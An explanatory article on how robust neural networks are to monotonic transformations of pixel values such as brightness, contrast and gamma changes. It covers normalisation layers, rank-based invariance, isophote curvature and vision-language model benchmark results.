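# How robust neural networks are to monotonic transformations of their inputs

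## What a monotonic transformation is and which image changes count as one

A monotonic transformation of an image, or of any other list of numbers, changes the values but keeps their order from lowest to highest. For example, brightening a photograph makes every pixel lighter, but a pixel that was darker than its neighbour stays darker. People rarely have trouble recognising the brightened picture. A neural network is a program that learns to label images by adjusting its internal numbers until it labels example images correctly. Brightening changes the network's inputs, and its usual design doesn't guarantee that it will give the same answer. Engineers mainly make networks less sensitive to these changes by replacing the raw values with ranks or normalised values before the network receives them, or by training the network on altered copies of its examples.

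### The definition

A monotonic transformation applies one strictly increasing function g to every value x₁, x₂, ..., xₙ of an input. Strictly increasing means that u < v always implies g(u) < g(v). The transformation therefore keeps the values in the same order, and equal values stay equal. Since g never gives two different values the same result, anyone who knows g can undo it. Mathematicians also call a function monotonic if it reverses the order throughout, or if it never decreases but levels off in places. Here "monotonic" means only strictly increasing, and functions that reverse the order are called order-reversing.

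A related concept in image processing is the point operation. Elgammal's Rutgers University lecture notes, *Point Operations in Digital Images*, define it as a mapping of pixel values that does not change the image's size, geometry or local structure. Each new value depends on the old value at the same position. Elgammal calls the operation homogeneous if the function is the same at every position. Every monotonic transformation of an image is therefore a homogeneous point operation, but some homogeneous point operations are not monotonic. Thresholding, one of his examples, is not monotonic because it turns a range of greys into a single value.

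### Offset, contrast and gamma

Most of the changes that researchers apply to images follow one of three formulas. Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). An offset adds a constant to each value, a contrast change stretches or squeezes the values around a pivot m, and a gamma change raises each value to a positive power. The table shows the results for an image of four pixels, (0.04, 0.16, 0.36, 0.64), whose mean is 0.30.

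| Change | Formula | Result | Gaps between neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | x | (0.04, 0.16, 0.36, 0.64) | 0.12, 0.20, 0.28 |
| Offset, b = 0.1 | x + b | (0.14, 0.26, 0.46, 0.74) | 0.12, 0.20, 0.28 |
| Contrast, a = 0.5, m = 0.30 | a(x − m) + m, with a > 0 | (0.17, 0.23, 0.33, 0.47) | 0.06, 0.10, 0.14 |
| Gamma, γ = 0.5 | x^γ, with γ > 0 | (0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 |

The order is the same in every row. An offset leaves the gaps between values unchanged, and a contrast change multiplies them all by a, so both keep the gaps in the ratio 3 to 5 to 7. The gamma change makes the gaps equal. Multiplying out the contrast formula gives ax + (1 − a)m, which is a gain of a plus an offset of (1 − a)m. Offset and contrast changes therefore both have the form ax + b. Gamma does not, so a method that handles every gain and offset can still fail on it.

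Girod (2013), in *Brightness and Contrast Adjustment*, compares multiplying the pixel values to changing the camera's exposure time, and changing gamma to loading a different photographic film. The exposure comparison still holds when the camera stores a power of the light, but the factor changes. If the stored value is the square root of the light, doubling the exposure multiplies it by about 1.41. Siebert, in *Differential Invariants under Gamma Correction*, notes that many cameras apply a gamma curve while they form the image, and that exponents below 1 spread the dark values over a larger range. In the four-pixel example, the gap between the two darkest pixels grows from 0.12 to 0.20, while the gap between the two brightest shrinks from 0.28 to 0.20.

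Image software uses the terms "brightness" and "contrast" inconsistently. The documentation page *Adjustment* for Kornia, a library of image operations, lists two brightness functions, one that adds a factor and one that multiplies by it. It also lists two contrast functions, one that multiplies by a factor and one that blends the image with its mean grey level. Kornia therefore has the same multiplication under both names. PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.transforms.v2.functional._color* multiplies for brightness and blends with the mean for contrast. All of these operations are strictly increasing for a positive factor, as long as no value leaves the permitted range. But one experiment on "brightness" may have tested an offset and another a gain, in which case their results are not directly comparable.

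### What breaks the definition

Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. Adding 0.7 to the four pixels gives (0.74, 0.86, 1.06, 1.34), which software clips to (0.74, 0.86, 1, 1). The two brightest pixels are now tied, and subtracting 0.7 again yields (0.04, 0.16, 0.30, 0.30), which does not restore the difference between them. More generally, Elgammal states that a point operation can only shift and merge the entries of an image's histogram, the count of pixels at each grey level, and that merging is irreversible.

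Rounding also creates ties, though less visibly. Digital images typically have 256 grey levels, or 8 bits per value (Girod, 2013, *Point Operations*). When PyTorch halves the brightness of an 8-bit image, it converts the results back to whole numbers, so levels 100 and 101 both become 50. Strong contrast reductions merge far more levels. ImageNet-C is a benchmark of photographs degraded in various ways at five severities. YAMLE, a software library with an adapted copy of the ImageNet-C code, multiplies contrast by 0.4 at the mildest severity and by 0.05 at the strongest for images at least 64 pixels across. At 0.05, the full range of 255 steps shrinks to fewer than 13, so an 8-bit file can hold at most 14 distinct levels per colour channel. A network that fails on such an image may fail because of the contrast change itself or because most of the fine detail is gone.

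Clipping and rounding never make a darker pixel brighter than a lighter one. The photographic negative, 1 − x, does this to every pair of unequal pixels, and the four pixels become (0.96, 0.84, 0.64, 0.36). No information is lost, since a second negative restores the original, but the negative reverses order, so a network's accuracy on negatives is a separate question from its accuracy on brightened images. Solarising, as Kornia defines it, inverts only the values at or above a threshold, so it preserves order among the values below the threshold and reverses it among the rest. With a threshold of 0.5, the brightest of the four pixels moves from 0.64 to 0.36, the value of the third pixel, and any pixel brighter than 0.64 would become darker than the third.

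Lighting changes in real scenes often affect only part of an image. If a shadow halves the value of only the last pixel, the image becomes (0.04, 0.16, 0.36, 0.32), and the last two pixels have swapped order in brightness. Halving is a strictly increasing function, but this change is not a monotonic transformation of the image because the function applied depends on the pixel's position. Elgammal calls such an operation nonhomogeneous. The order is still preserved among pixels inside the shadow and among pixels outside it. Methods that compare each pixel only with its close neighbours exploit this. For example, the local transforms in *Non-Parametric Local Transforms for Computing Visual Correspondence* (Zabih and Woodfill, 1994) rely on the relative order of nearby intensities.

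The brightness change in ImageNet-C breaks the definition in a less obvious way. The code in YAMLE converts each pixel to hue, saturation and value, where "value" means the largest of the three colour numbers, adds a constant to the value, and converts back. Hue and saturation stay fixed, so this multiplies all three colours of a pixel by a factor that depends on that pixel's own maximum. For example, adding 0.1, the mildest setting for larger images, turns a grey pixel (0.2, 0.2, 0.2) into (0.3, 0.3, 0.3) and a blue one (0.24, 0.24, 0.8) into (0.27, 0.27, 0.9). The blue pixel had more red than the grey pixel before the change and has less after it, so no single increasing function of the red values can reproduce the change on a colour photograph. On a greyscale picture, the operation just adds a constant and clips the result. Results on this benchmark's brightness images are therefore evidence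 about something close to a monotonic transformation.

### One map, a map per channel, a map per feature

A colour image has three values at each position, one per channel, and the channels can either share the same g or each have their own. To reduce contrast, PyTorch computes a single mean grey level for the whole image and moves all three channels towards it. TensorFlow and the ImageNet-C code compute a separate mean for each channel. Both operations are called contrast adjustment, but they can have different effects. For example, a pixel might have red at 0.5 and blue at 0.4 in an image whose mean red is 0.2 and mean blue is 0.8. Halving the contrast with separate means changes red to 0.35 and blue to 0.60, so the pixel now has more blue than red. With one shared mean, red stays higher than blue by 0.05.

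Per-channel maps describe some real changes reasonably well, such as a switch from daylight to a yellowish lamp. *Illuminant and device invariant colour using histogram equalisation* shows that if a change of lighting or camera preserves the rank order of the sensor responses, then equalising each channel's histogram (remapping the values so that they spread evenly over the range) gives the same result under both conditions. A shadow across half the scene does not preserve the rank order, so the result does not apply to it.

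A third arrangement occurs in tables of measurements, such as a dataset of patients and genes, where a new laboratory method might stretch only one gene's readings. Suppose patient A has readings of 2 and 5 for two genes, patient B has 3 and 4, and the new method multiplies the first gene's readings by ten. Patient A now has 20 and 5, and patient B has 30 and 4. Patient B still has the higher reading for the first gene, but the order of the two genes within each patient has reversed.

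| Arrangement | Comparisons that survive | Comparisons that can change |
|---|---|---|
| One map for all values of an input | Any two values in that input, including red against blue | Values in that input against values in another |
| A separate map per colour channel | Two values in the same channel of one image | Red against blue, even within one pixel |
| A separate map per feature, shared by the whole dataset | The same feature in two records | Two features within one record |

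This distinction determines which remedy can work. Ranking the values within each image removes the effect of a monotonic transformation applied identically to all of them. Ranking patient A's gene values against each other would give different results before and after the change of laboratory method, but ranking the patients on each gene would give the same results.

### What a convolutional network does with pixel values

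Most of the image experiments use convolutional networks, whose basic part is the filter, a small grid of numbers called weights. The network slides the filter across the image, multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath, adds up the products and adds a constant called the bias. Training sets the weights and the bias. In a colour image, a first-layer filter normally sums over all three colour channels, so its output can depend on differences between red and blue as much as on differences between neighbouring pixels.

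The simplest useful filter for the four-pixel image has the weights (−1, +1). It subtracts each pixel from the next to get the gaps, 0.12, 0.20 and 0.28. Adding a bias of −0.25 gives the sums −0.13, −0.05 and 0.03. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) then replaces every negative number with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Its outputs, called activations, are 0, 0 and 0.03, so the filter detects one edge, at the bright end. After the gamma change, every gap is 0.20, every sum is −0.05 and every activation is 0. The filter no longer detects the edge, though the order of the pixels is the same as before. An offset without clipping would not have changed the activations, but halving the contrast would also have made them all 0.

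A full network stacks many layers of such filters, and each layer takes the previous layer's activations as input. The last layer produces a score for every class (dog, cat, lorry), and the class with the highest score is the network's answer. Many networks also contain batch normalisation, which subtracts a mean from a filter's outputs, divides them by a standard deviation, and then applies a learned gain and offset. During training, the mean and standard deviation come from the batch, the group of images being processed together. After training, the network ordinarily uses fixed averages stored during training, so a dark photograph and a bright one go through the same subtraction and division, and neither is normalised individually.

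### Robustness and invariance

Suppose a network gives a photograph of a dog a score of 0.9 for "dog" and 0.1 for "cat", and gives a darkened copy 0.6 and 0.4. It classifies both correctly, and if its accuracy holds up in this way across a test set, it is robust to the darkening. It is not invariant, because its output has changed. A network can also be invariant without being accurate. One that returned 0.9 for "dog" for every picture would be invariant to darkening but unable to distinguish dogs from cats.

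Researchers also measure invariance inside the network. *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (2023) estimates it by recording how much the activations of single units or whole layers change when the input changes. The method also applies to brightness changes, but the numerical results do not, because the experiments use rotations, scalings and translations. A neuron that is inactive on an image before and after a change counts as unchanged in such a measurement, even though it contributes nothing to recognising the image. *Robustness to Transformations Across Categories* (2020) therefore counts invariance only in neurons that the image activates. In the edge filter example above, two of the three activations are zero both before and after the gamma change. Counting all three would make the filter two-thirds invariant, although the only activation that carried information has vanished.

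A quantity that is exactly invariant in theory tends to be only approximately invariant on real images. Siebert built one from the rates at which brightness changes across an image, combined so that the gamma exponent cancels. He compared photographs of the same scenes taken with the camera's own gamma correction off and on. Across ten test images, after light smoothing, only about half of the points agreed to within 20 percent. Much of the error came from flat regions, where brightness varies too little for the formula to be reliable.

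## What mathematics says full invariance requires

A network can be exactly invariant to a family of transformations only if its output doesn't depend on anything about the input that those transformations can change. For gain and offset, the output can't depend on the image's mean or standard deviation. For all monotonic transformations, it can depend only on the order of the values.

### What one filter does with gain and offset

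A first-layer filter with weights w and bias c returns w·x + c, where x is the patch of pixels under the filter and w·x is the sum of the products. If the image changes from x to ax + b, the filter returns

w·(ax + b) + c = a(w·x) + b·sum(w) + c.

The offset b changes a filter's output by b times the sum of the filter's weights. The weights of the edge filter (−1, +1) sum to zero, so it cancels any offset. The weights of an averaging filter (0.5, 0.5) sum to 1, so an offset of 0.1 raises its outputs on the four-pixel image from 0.10, 0.26 and 0.50 to 0.20, 0.36 and 0.60. Ordinary training does not force the weights to sum to zero. Even with a zero-sum filter, the offset affects the output at the border if the software surrounds the image with zeros, because some of the weights then multiply zeros that the offset did not change.

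No choice of weights removes the gain, since a multiplies w·x whatever w is. The bias causes the errors, because it stays the same size while the rest of the sum shrinks or grows. This is why the edge filter, with its bias of −0.25, misses the edge at half the contrast. With no bias, its activations would only fall from 0.12, 0.20 and 0.28 to 0.06, 0.10 and 0.14. If no later layer has a bias either, and all the other operations also scale with their input, the gain passes through the whole network and multiplies every class score by a. The highest score remains the highest, so the label doesn't change. *Normalization Equivariance for Arbitrary Backbones, with Application to Image Denoising* (Saied and Fleuret, 2026) calls this property scale equivariance and describes earlier noise-removal networks that achieve it by having no biases. If the first-layer filters also sum to zero, offsets don't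 change the label either, apart from effects at the border.

A ReLU network's scores are continuous, meaning that they change as little as one likes if the input changes little enough. Suppose the score for "dog" were the same at every gain. Multiplying a photograph by 0.1, then 0.01, then 0.001 would not change the score, but the image would approach solid black. By continuity, the photograph must have the same score as a black image, and so must every other photograph. The only continuous functions that are invariant to every gain are therefore constant, like the network that returns 0.9 for every picture. A useful network must either be discontinuous at featureless images, usually because it divides by a quantity that shrinks with the contrast, or be invariant only on images that have some minimum contrast.

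### Stored statistics and the image's own statistics

After training, batch normalisation divides by a stored standard deviation, so the whole step is only a linear transform of each activation, as *Batch Normalization* (2015) points out. An engineer can merge it into the preceding filter by rescaling the weights and changing the bias. The formula above applies to the merged filter as to any other.

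The edge filter's outputs before the bias, 0.12, 0.20 and 0.28, have a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of about 0.065. If the training images gave the same mean and standard deviation, batch normalisation would turn these outputs into −1.22, 0 and 1.22. After the contrast is halved, batch normalisation would still subtract 0.20 and divide by 0.065, giving −2.14, −1.53 and −0.92. A ReLU would set all three to zero. Normalising with the altered image's own mean and standard deviation, 0.10 and 0.033, would give −1.22, 0 and 1.22 again.

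*Layer Normalization* (Ba, Kiros and Hinton, 2016) shows that batch normalisation is invariant to rescaling or shifting the entire dataset, because the statistics move with it, but not to rescaling a single example. Recomputing the statistics on a new camera's images can therefore correct a change that all of those images share, but it can't correct a collection in which some images are dark and others bright. *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm* (2021) treats the stored statistics as learned by the network from its training set, and links poor generalisation to statistics that do not suit the new data.

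Instance normalisation computes the statistics from each image separately. *Instance Normalization* (Ulyanov, 2016) introduced it for networks that repaint a photograph in the style of an artwork, and kept the per-image calculation at test time. *Improved Texture Networks* (2017) argues that the contrast of the result should come from the artwork, not the photograph. In the formulas in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization* (2017), the layer takes one mean and one standard deviation per channel over all positions in the image. In the filter formula, b·sum(w) + c is the same at every position, so for any weights, subtracting the mean removes it and dividing by the standard deviation removes a. The layer's formulas also add a small constant under the square root to avoid division by zero, so the cancellation is only approximate on very flat images.

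Using a single image's statistics isn't enough for invariance, because it also matters what the layer averages over. Layer normalisation averages over all the filters or units in a layer. An offset of b adds b·sum(w) to each unit, and sum(w) differs between units, so subtracting one common mean doesn't remove it. On the first two pixels, for example, the edge filter returns 0.12 and the averaging filter 0.10, which layer normalisation turns into (1, −1). After an offset of 0.1, the filters return 0.12 and 0.20, and the normalised pair is (−1, 1). A common variant divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) shows that this variant is invariant to rescaling its inputs but not to shifting them.

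| Normalisation after the first filter | Source of the statistics | Removes a gain on one image | Removes an offset on one image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch, after training | Training set | No | No |
| Layer | All units in the layer, one image | Yes, if no bias comes before it | No |
| Root mean square | All units in the layer, one image | Yes, if no bias comes before it | No |
| Instance | All positions in one channel, one image | Yes | Yes, apart from the border |

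### Standardising the input, with and without logarithms

The simplest remedy is to standardise the image before the network receives it. The four pixels have a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of about 0.227, so the first becomes (0.04 − 0.30)/0.227, or −1.14. The next table shows the same calculation for altered copies of the image, first with the pixel values and then with their logarithms.

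| Change to the four pixels | Standardised values | Standardised logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| None | (−1.14, −0.62, 0.26, 1.50) | (−1.53, −0.19, 0.58, 1.14) |
| Gain, a = 0.5 | (−1.14, −0.62, 0.26, 1.50) | (−1.53, −0.19, 0.58, 1.14) |
| Offset, b = 0.1 | (−1.14, −0.62, 0.26, 1.50) | (−1.39, −0.40, 0.52, 1.28) |
| Gamma, γ = 0.5 | (−1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34) | (−1.53, −0.19, 0.58, 1.14) |

Standardisation removes gain and offset but not gamma, because gamma changes the ratios between the gaps between pixel values. Taking logarithms first turns the gain into an offset and gamma into a gain, since log(ax^γ) = log a + γ log x, and standardisation then removes both. It no longer removes an offset in the original image, because log(x + b) does not simplify in this way, or a contrast change around the image's mean, because that contains an offset. Black pixels are a problem in practice, because the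 logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Adding a small constant to every pixel avoids this, but the constant is itself an offset and makes the cancellation inexact. Some researchers nonetheless train networks on logarithmic images.

Siebert's gamma invariant applies the same algebra to derivatives. If f is the brightness along a line, the first and second derivatives of log f don't depend on the gain, and both are proportional to γ. Their ratio, f f′/(f f″ − f′²), therefore depends on neither the gain nor γ.

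Standardising an image discards nothing that a classifier invariant to gain and offset could have used. Suppose a classifier h satisfies h(ax + b) = h(x) for every positive a and every b. If the image x has mean μ and standard deviation s, setting a = 1/s and b = −μ/s makes ax + b the standardised image, so h gives the same answer for the image and its standardised version. Every such classifier is therefore equivalent to standardisation followed by some function. Saied and Fleuret prove the corresponding result for networks that output an image. The output should then undergo the same gain and offset as the input, so f(ax + b) = af(x) + b, and every such f consists of standardising the image, processing it, and then restoring the original mean and standard deviation.

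Uniform images are the exception, since their standard deviation is zero. Adding an offset can turn any uniform image into any other, so an invariant classifier must give the same label to an all-black image and an all-white one. Saied and Fleuret's image-to-image functions must return any uniform image unchanged.

Their theorem also implies that a network can contain any layers if the standardising is done outside it. Earlier designs made every layer respect gain and offset, which ruled out standard parts of transformers such as layer normalisation and softmax attention. Softmax turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and multiplying the scores changes the weights. In Saied and Fleuret's timings on a graphics processor, constraining every layer of a convolutional network made each training step take 1.60 times as long and each prediction 1.69 times as long as in the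 unmodified network, while standardising outside the network added no measurable time. They tested noise removal, so little can be concluded from their results about recognition accuracy.

For a colour image, the engineer must also choose between one mean and standard deviation for all three channels and separate ones for each. Shared statistics remove a gain and offset common to all the channels. Separate statistics remove each channel's own gain and offset, which also covers a simple change of lamp colour. But they can make red-tinted and blue-tinted copies of a photograph identical, which is a loss if the tint helps identify the object.

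### Why only the ranks survive

The rank representation replaces each value with its position in the sorted order of the same input. Kim (2025), in *Structural Incompatibility of Differentiable Sorting and Within-Vector Rank Normalization*, scales the positions to run from 0 to 1:

ρᵢ(x) = (number of values in x that are lower than xᵢ) / (n − 1).

The four pixels become (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1), and every altered copy in the table above has the same ranks. A strictly increasing function never changes which values are lower than xᵢ, so it never changes the pixels' ranks. A photographic negative changes each pixel's rank from ρ to 1 − ρ if no two pixels are equal, so ranking does not make a network invariant to negatives.

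Kim proves that if a function Q gives the same output for x and g(x) whenever g is strictly increasing, then Q can depend only on the ranks of the values in x. The paper is a short, single-author preprint from December 2025 with no experiments, but its central argument is easy to check.

1. Take any two inputs x and x′ whose values have the same order, with no ties. For example, x could be (0.04, 0.16, 0.36, 0.64) and x′ could be (0.10, 0.11, 0.90, 0.95).
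2. Sort the values of each input from lowest to highest. Let g send the lowest value of x to the lowest value of x′, the second lowest to the second lowest, and so on.
3. Join these points with straight lines, and continue with slope 1 beyond the two ends. Each line rises, because the sorted values of x′ rise, so g is strictly increasing.
4. Since the two inputs have the same order, g turns x into x′ at every position. Q is invariant, so Q(x′) = Q(g(x)) = Q(x).
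5. Q therefore has one output for each order, and each order has its own rank representation. So Q(x) = H(ρ(x)) for some function H, which means that Q depends on the ranks alone.

In the example in step 1, the pixels of x rise fairly steadily, while x′ has two nearly equal dark pixels and two nearly equal bright ones, with a sharp edge between the pairs. A fully invariant network must treat them as the same image, so it loses this difference. Standardised four-pixel images can still vary continuously, but if there are no ties, four pixels can be ranked in only 24 ways.

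Kim's theorem covers only inputs without ties, and an 8-bit greyscale picture with more than 256 pixels must have ties. The argument extends easily to ties, because a strictly increasing function keeps equal values equal and the formula for ρ gives tied pixels the same rank. Clipping is harder to handle because it creates new ties, which change the ranks. After the offset of 0.7, the ranks of the four pixels become (0, 1/3, 2/3, 2/3).

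The theorem also assumes that the same function is applied to the whole input. If each colour channel can have its own increasing function, applying the same construction to each channel leaves only the ranks within that channel. For tables of measurements, the equivalent is to fit a quantile map to each feature. Invariance to every increasing function is also a very strong requirement. A network that only has to be invariant to the gamma curves of a few cameras can keep much more information than the ranks.

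### Smooth approximations to ranking

Training adjusts a network by following derivatives, and ranks have a derivative of zero almost everywhere, because a slight change to one value usually doesn't change the order. This is an obstacle if the network has to rank values that it computes itself, but not if software ranks the pixels before the network receives them, since nothing before that point is trained. *SoftSort* (Prillo and Eisenschlos, 2020) offers a smooth replacement that gives each position in the sorted list a set of weights over the original values, with more weight on the values closest to the one that belongs there.

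Smoothness comes at the expense of invariance. Kim's counterexample has two values, x₁ and x₂, and the smooth output

Q(x₁, x₂) = exp(−(x₁ − x₂)²) / (1 + exp(−(x₁ − x₂)²)).

The output for (1, 0) is about 0.269. Doubling both values gives (2, 0), which has the same order, but the output falls to about 0.018. The difference is about 0.251, whereas it would be zero for an invariant function.

This formula squares the gap, but SoftSort uses absolute differences by default, because Prillo and Eisenschlos tried both and found that absolute differences worked marginally better. With absolute differences and the smoothing setting at 1, the corresponding weight falls from 0.269 to 0.119, so the violation remains, at about 0.150. Standardising the values first would fix this example, which only involves a gain, but a gamma change to a longer list would still alter the gaps. Prillo and Eisenschlos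 also prove that picking the largest weight for each position recovers the exact order. That result is invariant, but it has the same useless derivatives as ordinary sorting.

Kim also claims that "batchwise" ranking methods fail because an item's output depends on the other items in the batch. In Kim's example, the number 0 has rank 1 among −2, −1.5 and 0, where it is the highest, and rank 0 among 0, 2 and 2.5, where it is the lowest. The claim is correct for this example, in which each sample is a single number and the method ranks samples against each other. But exact ranking would fail in the same way, so smoothing is not the cause.

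Kim puts NeuralSort, an earlier smooth sorting method, in this group. But Prillo and Eisenschlos define NeuralSort on one list of values, and its formula uses only the values in that list. If the list is the pixels of one photograph, no other photograph can affect the result. The claim about batches is therefore an objection to ranking across samples, not to ranking the pixels within an image. NeuralSort is still not invariant, because it depends on the gaps between values, as SoftSort does. For the pair (1, 0), its weights for the highest position are the same as default SoftSort's, and they change in the same way when both values are doubled.

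An ordinary ReLU network can also approximate ranking without a special sorting layer. In *The Median is Easier than it Looks*, Dutta, Safran and Valiant (2026) construct a network with two hidden layers that sorts d inputs. The first layer compares every pair, and the second adds up the comparisons to find each value's position. Each comparison is a steep ramp, such as ReLU(1000t) − ReLU(1000t − 1), which is 0 if the difference t between two inputs is negative or zero, and 1 if t is at least 0.001. The smallest gap in the four-pixel image is 0.12, so these comparisons would stay correct until its contrast fell below about 1/120 of the original.

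The construction needs a large network for images, because the number of units grows with d² and even a 32 by 32 greyscale picture has 523,776 pairs of pixels. Dutta and colleagues also give a network whose width grows in proportion to d, but it finds only the median and needs a depth of 46. Their error bounds are averages over inputs whose values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, so near-ties are rarer than in a photograph with a clear sky. They prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them.

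### What the invariance costs

Ranks are most sensitive to noise when values are nearly tied. Four pixels in an almost flat region might have the values (0.500, 0.501, 0.502, 0.503). Noise could change them to (0.503, 0.502, 0.501, 0.500), moving each pixel by at most 0.003, which is less than one grey level in an 8-bit image. This would completely reverse the ranks, from (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) to (1, 2/3, 1/3, 0).

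Every fully invariant function has this problem somewhere, unless it is constant. Suppose a function gives different outputs for two pixel orders. Repeatedly swapping pixels that are adjacent in rank turns one order into the other, so at least one of these swaps must change the output. An increasing function can bring the values of those two pixels arbitrarily close together without changing the output. So however small the noise, there is an image in which it can swap the two pixels and make the output jump. SoftSort avoids the jump because its output depends on the gap between pixel values, but this also means it is not invariant.

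A single swap barely changes the rank representation of a large image, because each of the two ranks moves by only 1/(n − 1). Large flat areas are a bigger problem, because ranking can turn their faint noise into one of the strongest patterns in the input. Suppose half the pixels in a photograph are sky, with values between 0.70 and 0.71, and no other pixels fall in that range. If the whole image has a standard deviation of 0.2, the sky's values span 0.05 standard deviations. After ranking, they span half of the range from 0 to 1, or about 1.7 standard deviations of the ranks. Standardisation amplifies noise this much only if the whole image is nearly flat.

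Kim's stability condition doesn't exclude any of this. It requires that |Q(x) − Q(x′)| ≤ L‖ρ(x) − ρ(x′)‖ for some constant L, so that similar ranks give similar outputs, but it doesn't limit how far the ranks can move when the pixels barely change. In the noisy four-pixel region, the pixels move a total distance of about 0.0045 and the ranks move about 1.49, the largest distance possible for four values. Kim also notes that any function of the ranks meets the condition if L is large enough, because there are only finitely many orders.

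### The geometry of equal-intensity lines

Florack, ter Haar Romeny and colleagues (1994) studied invariance to arbitrary monotonic transformations in *General Intensity Transformations and Differential Invariants*. They described an image through its isophotes, the lines that connect points of equal intensity. The textbook chapter *Differential structure of images* compares isophotes to the contour lines on a map, with brightness as height. A monotonic transformation changes the brightness assigned to each isophote but not its position or shape. For example, if a blurred spot has a circular isophote with a radius of 5 pixels, that circle has a curvature of 1/5 before and after any such transformation.

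The invariants of Florack and colleagues are measurements of this geometry, calculated from derivatives of the image. Let L be the brightness, and let g be the function applied to it. The first derivative in any direction becomes g′ times its old value, where g′ is the slope of g at that brightness. The second derivative becomes

g′ × (second derivative of L) + g″ × (first derivative of L)².

For a gain and offset, g″ is zero, so all derivatives are multiplied by the same factor and the ratio of any two is invariant. For gamma and other curved functions, the term containing g″ makes most ratios change. That term vanishes in the direction tangent to an isophote, because brightness is constant along the isophote and the first derivative in that direction is therefore zero. The isophote's curvature is, up to sign, the second derivative along the tangent divided by the first derivative across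 the isophote. The transformation multiplies both by g′, which cancels, so the curvature is invariant.

Isophotes keep much the same information as ranks, but locally. The line through a point separates brighter pixels nearby from darker ones, and measuring its curvature requires only a small neighbourhood. A shadow that halves the brightness of part of a scene can therefore leave the curvatures inside it unchanged, although it changes the ranks over the whole image. A photographic negative has the same isophotes as the original, so the lines alone do not show which side is brighter. Florack and colleagues keep that information by pointing one axis of their coordinate system towards increasing brightness.

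Like Siebert's invariant, the curvature is unreliable in flat regions. The first derivative there is zero or close to it, so the formula's denominator is too.

Smoothing also adds an error, which is greatest at the opposite extreme, where neighbouring pixels differ most. Software estimates derivatives after blurring the image slightly. Florack and colleagues apply g after that blurring, whereas a camera applies its gamma curve before it. Averaging pixels of 0.04 and 0.64 and then taking the square root gives 0.58, but taking the square roots first and then averaging gives 0.50. Siebert found large errors in his gamma invariant at edges with very high contrast, even when he applied the gamma change in software, and attributed them to this smoothing.

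## How trained vision models respond to changes in brightness and contrast

An ordinary network is not exactly invariant to gain, offset or gamma, but it can still be robust to them if the right class keeps the highest score. How often that happens has to be measured on trained models. Recent models that answer questions about pictures lost less than two percentage points of accuracy on average on very dark versions of the pictures, but about ten points on photographic negatives.

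### Vision-language models and dark pictures

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested eleven vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and write an answer. The models come from four families that anyone can download: Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3. They have between 4 and 30 billion weights, so the results may not hold for the largest commercial systems. The averages given here are for the nine models that answered with a single letter. The other two write out their reasoning first, and the paper reports their results separately.

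The benchmark contains 49 kinds of image change, such as blur, noise, rotation and darkening. Forty-two of them have three severities each and the other seven are either on or off, which makes 133 altered versions of each image. The questions are multiple choice. MMBench supplies 869 of them, mostly about what is visible in the picture, and MMMU-Pro supplies 532 professional-level questions in subjects from science to the humanities. The benchmark alters only the images, not the text.

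The nine models answered 88.2 percent of the MMBench questions correctly with the original images. The strongest darkening, with a brightness factor of 0.1, lowered their average accuracy by 1.6 points. If the software multiplies every pixel value by this factor and stores the result in 8 bits, only about 26 of the 256 levels remain. Average accuracy rose by 0.1 or 0.2 points with brightness factors of 0.7 and 0.3 and with gamma exponents of 1.3 and 2.0, which also darken an image, though Saxena and colleagues caution that gains this small may be noise.

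Glass blur, which imitates the view through a frosted window, lowered scores by 8.1 points at its mildest setting. Most people would find the blurred picture much easier to see than the dark one, so how bad an image looks to people is a poor guide to how hard it is for these models. But glass blur is unusual because the drop shrinks as the setting gets stronger, from 7.0 to 4.1 points for the Qwen models and from 9.8 to 7.1 for the InternVL models. Software usually produces this effect by shuffling neighbouring pixels and blurring the result, so a stronger blur may hide some of the shuffling. The difference between the 1.6-point drop for darkness and the 8.1-point drop for glass blur therefore doesn't show how much worse blur is than darkness in general.

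The benchmark also reduces contrast to 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 of the original and raises it by factors of up to 3. Saxena and colleagues give no average loss for these changes, but they list the five most harmful changes for each model at each severity. On MMBench, no brightness, contrast or gamma change appears in any of these lists. For Qwen3-VL-30B, the fifth-worst change at the strongest setting lowered the score by 5.7 points, so cutting contrast to a tenth lowered it by at most that much. The same upper bound for InternVL3.5-8B is 12.7 points, which is too high to be very informative. The benchmark has no separate exposure test, and darkening is the closest equivalent.

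### Small losses and changed answers

On MMBench, the strongest darkening changed an average of 4.2 percent of the models' answers from right to wrong. The share ranged from 2.5 percent for Qwen3-VL-30B to 6.6 percent for Gemma-3-12B. Size made no consistent difference, since among the Qwen models the share was 2.7 percent at 4 billion weights, 4.0 percent at 8 billion and 2.5 percent at 30 billion.

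The average loss of 1.6 points is smaller than the 4.2 percent of answers that went from right to wrong, because roughly 2 to 3 percent went from wrong to right. Darkening therefore changed whether an answer was correct in about one case in fifteen, but most of these changes cancelled out in the accuracy figure. The models are fairly robust to darkening but not invariant to it.

The paper's breakdown by model family reports an average accuracy loss of 3.99 points for the three Qwen models at the strongest darkening, but only 3.1 percent of their answers went from right to wrong on average. Accuracy cannot fall by more than that percentage, so at least one of the two figures must be wrong. The overall average loss of 1.6 points is consistent with the counts of changed answers.

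### Keeping the order and reversing it

The same benchmark includes some changes that preserve the order of the pixel values and others that reverse it. The first five changes in the table keep every pixel in the same position.

| Change | Effect on the order of values | Average loss on MMBench, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Autocontrast | Kept | 0.0 |
| Darkening, factor 0.1 | Kept, with many new ties | 1.6 |
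| Histogram equalisation | Kept within a channel, with some ties | 3.5 |
| Solarising, values of 200 and above | Reversed among the brightest values | 5.6 |
| Inversion (the negative) | Reversed throughout | 10.1 |
| Glass blur, mildest | Moves and mixes pixels | 8.1 |

Autocontrast stretches an image's pixel values so that the darkest becomes black and the lightest becomes white. It barely changes the many photographs that already contain nearly black and nearly white pixels. Only 0.2 percent of answers went from right to wrong, but this result is weak evidence of how models respond to larger changes in contrast.

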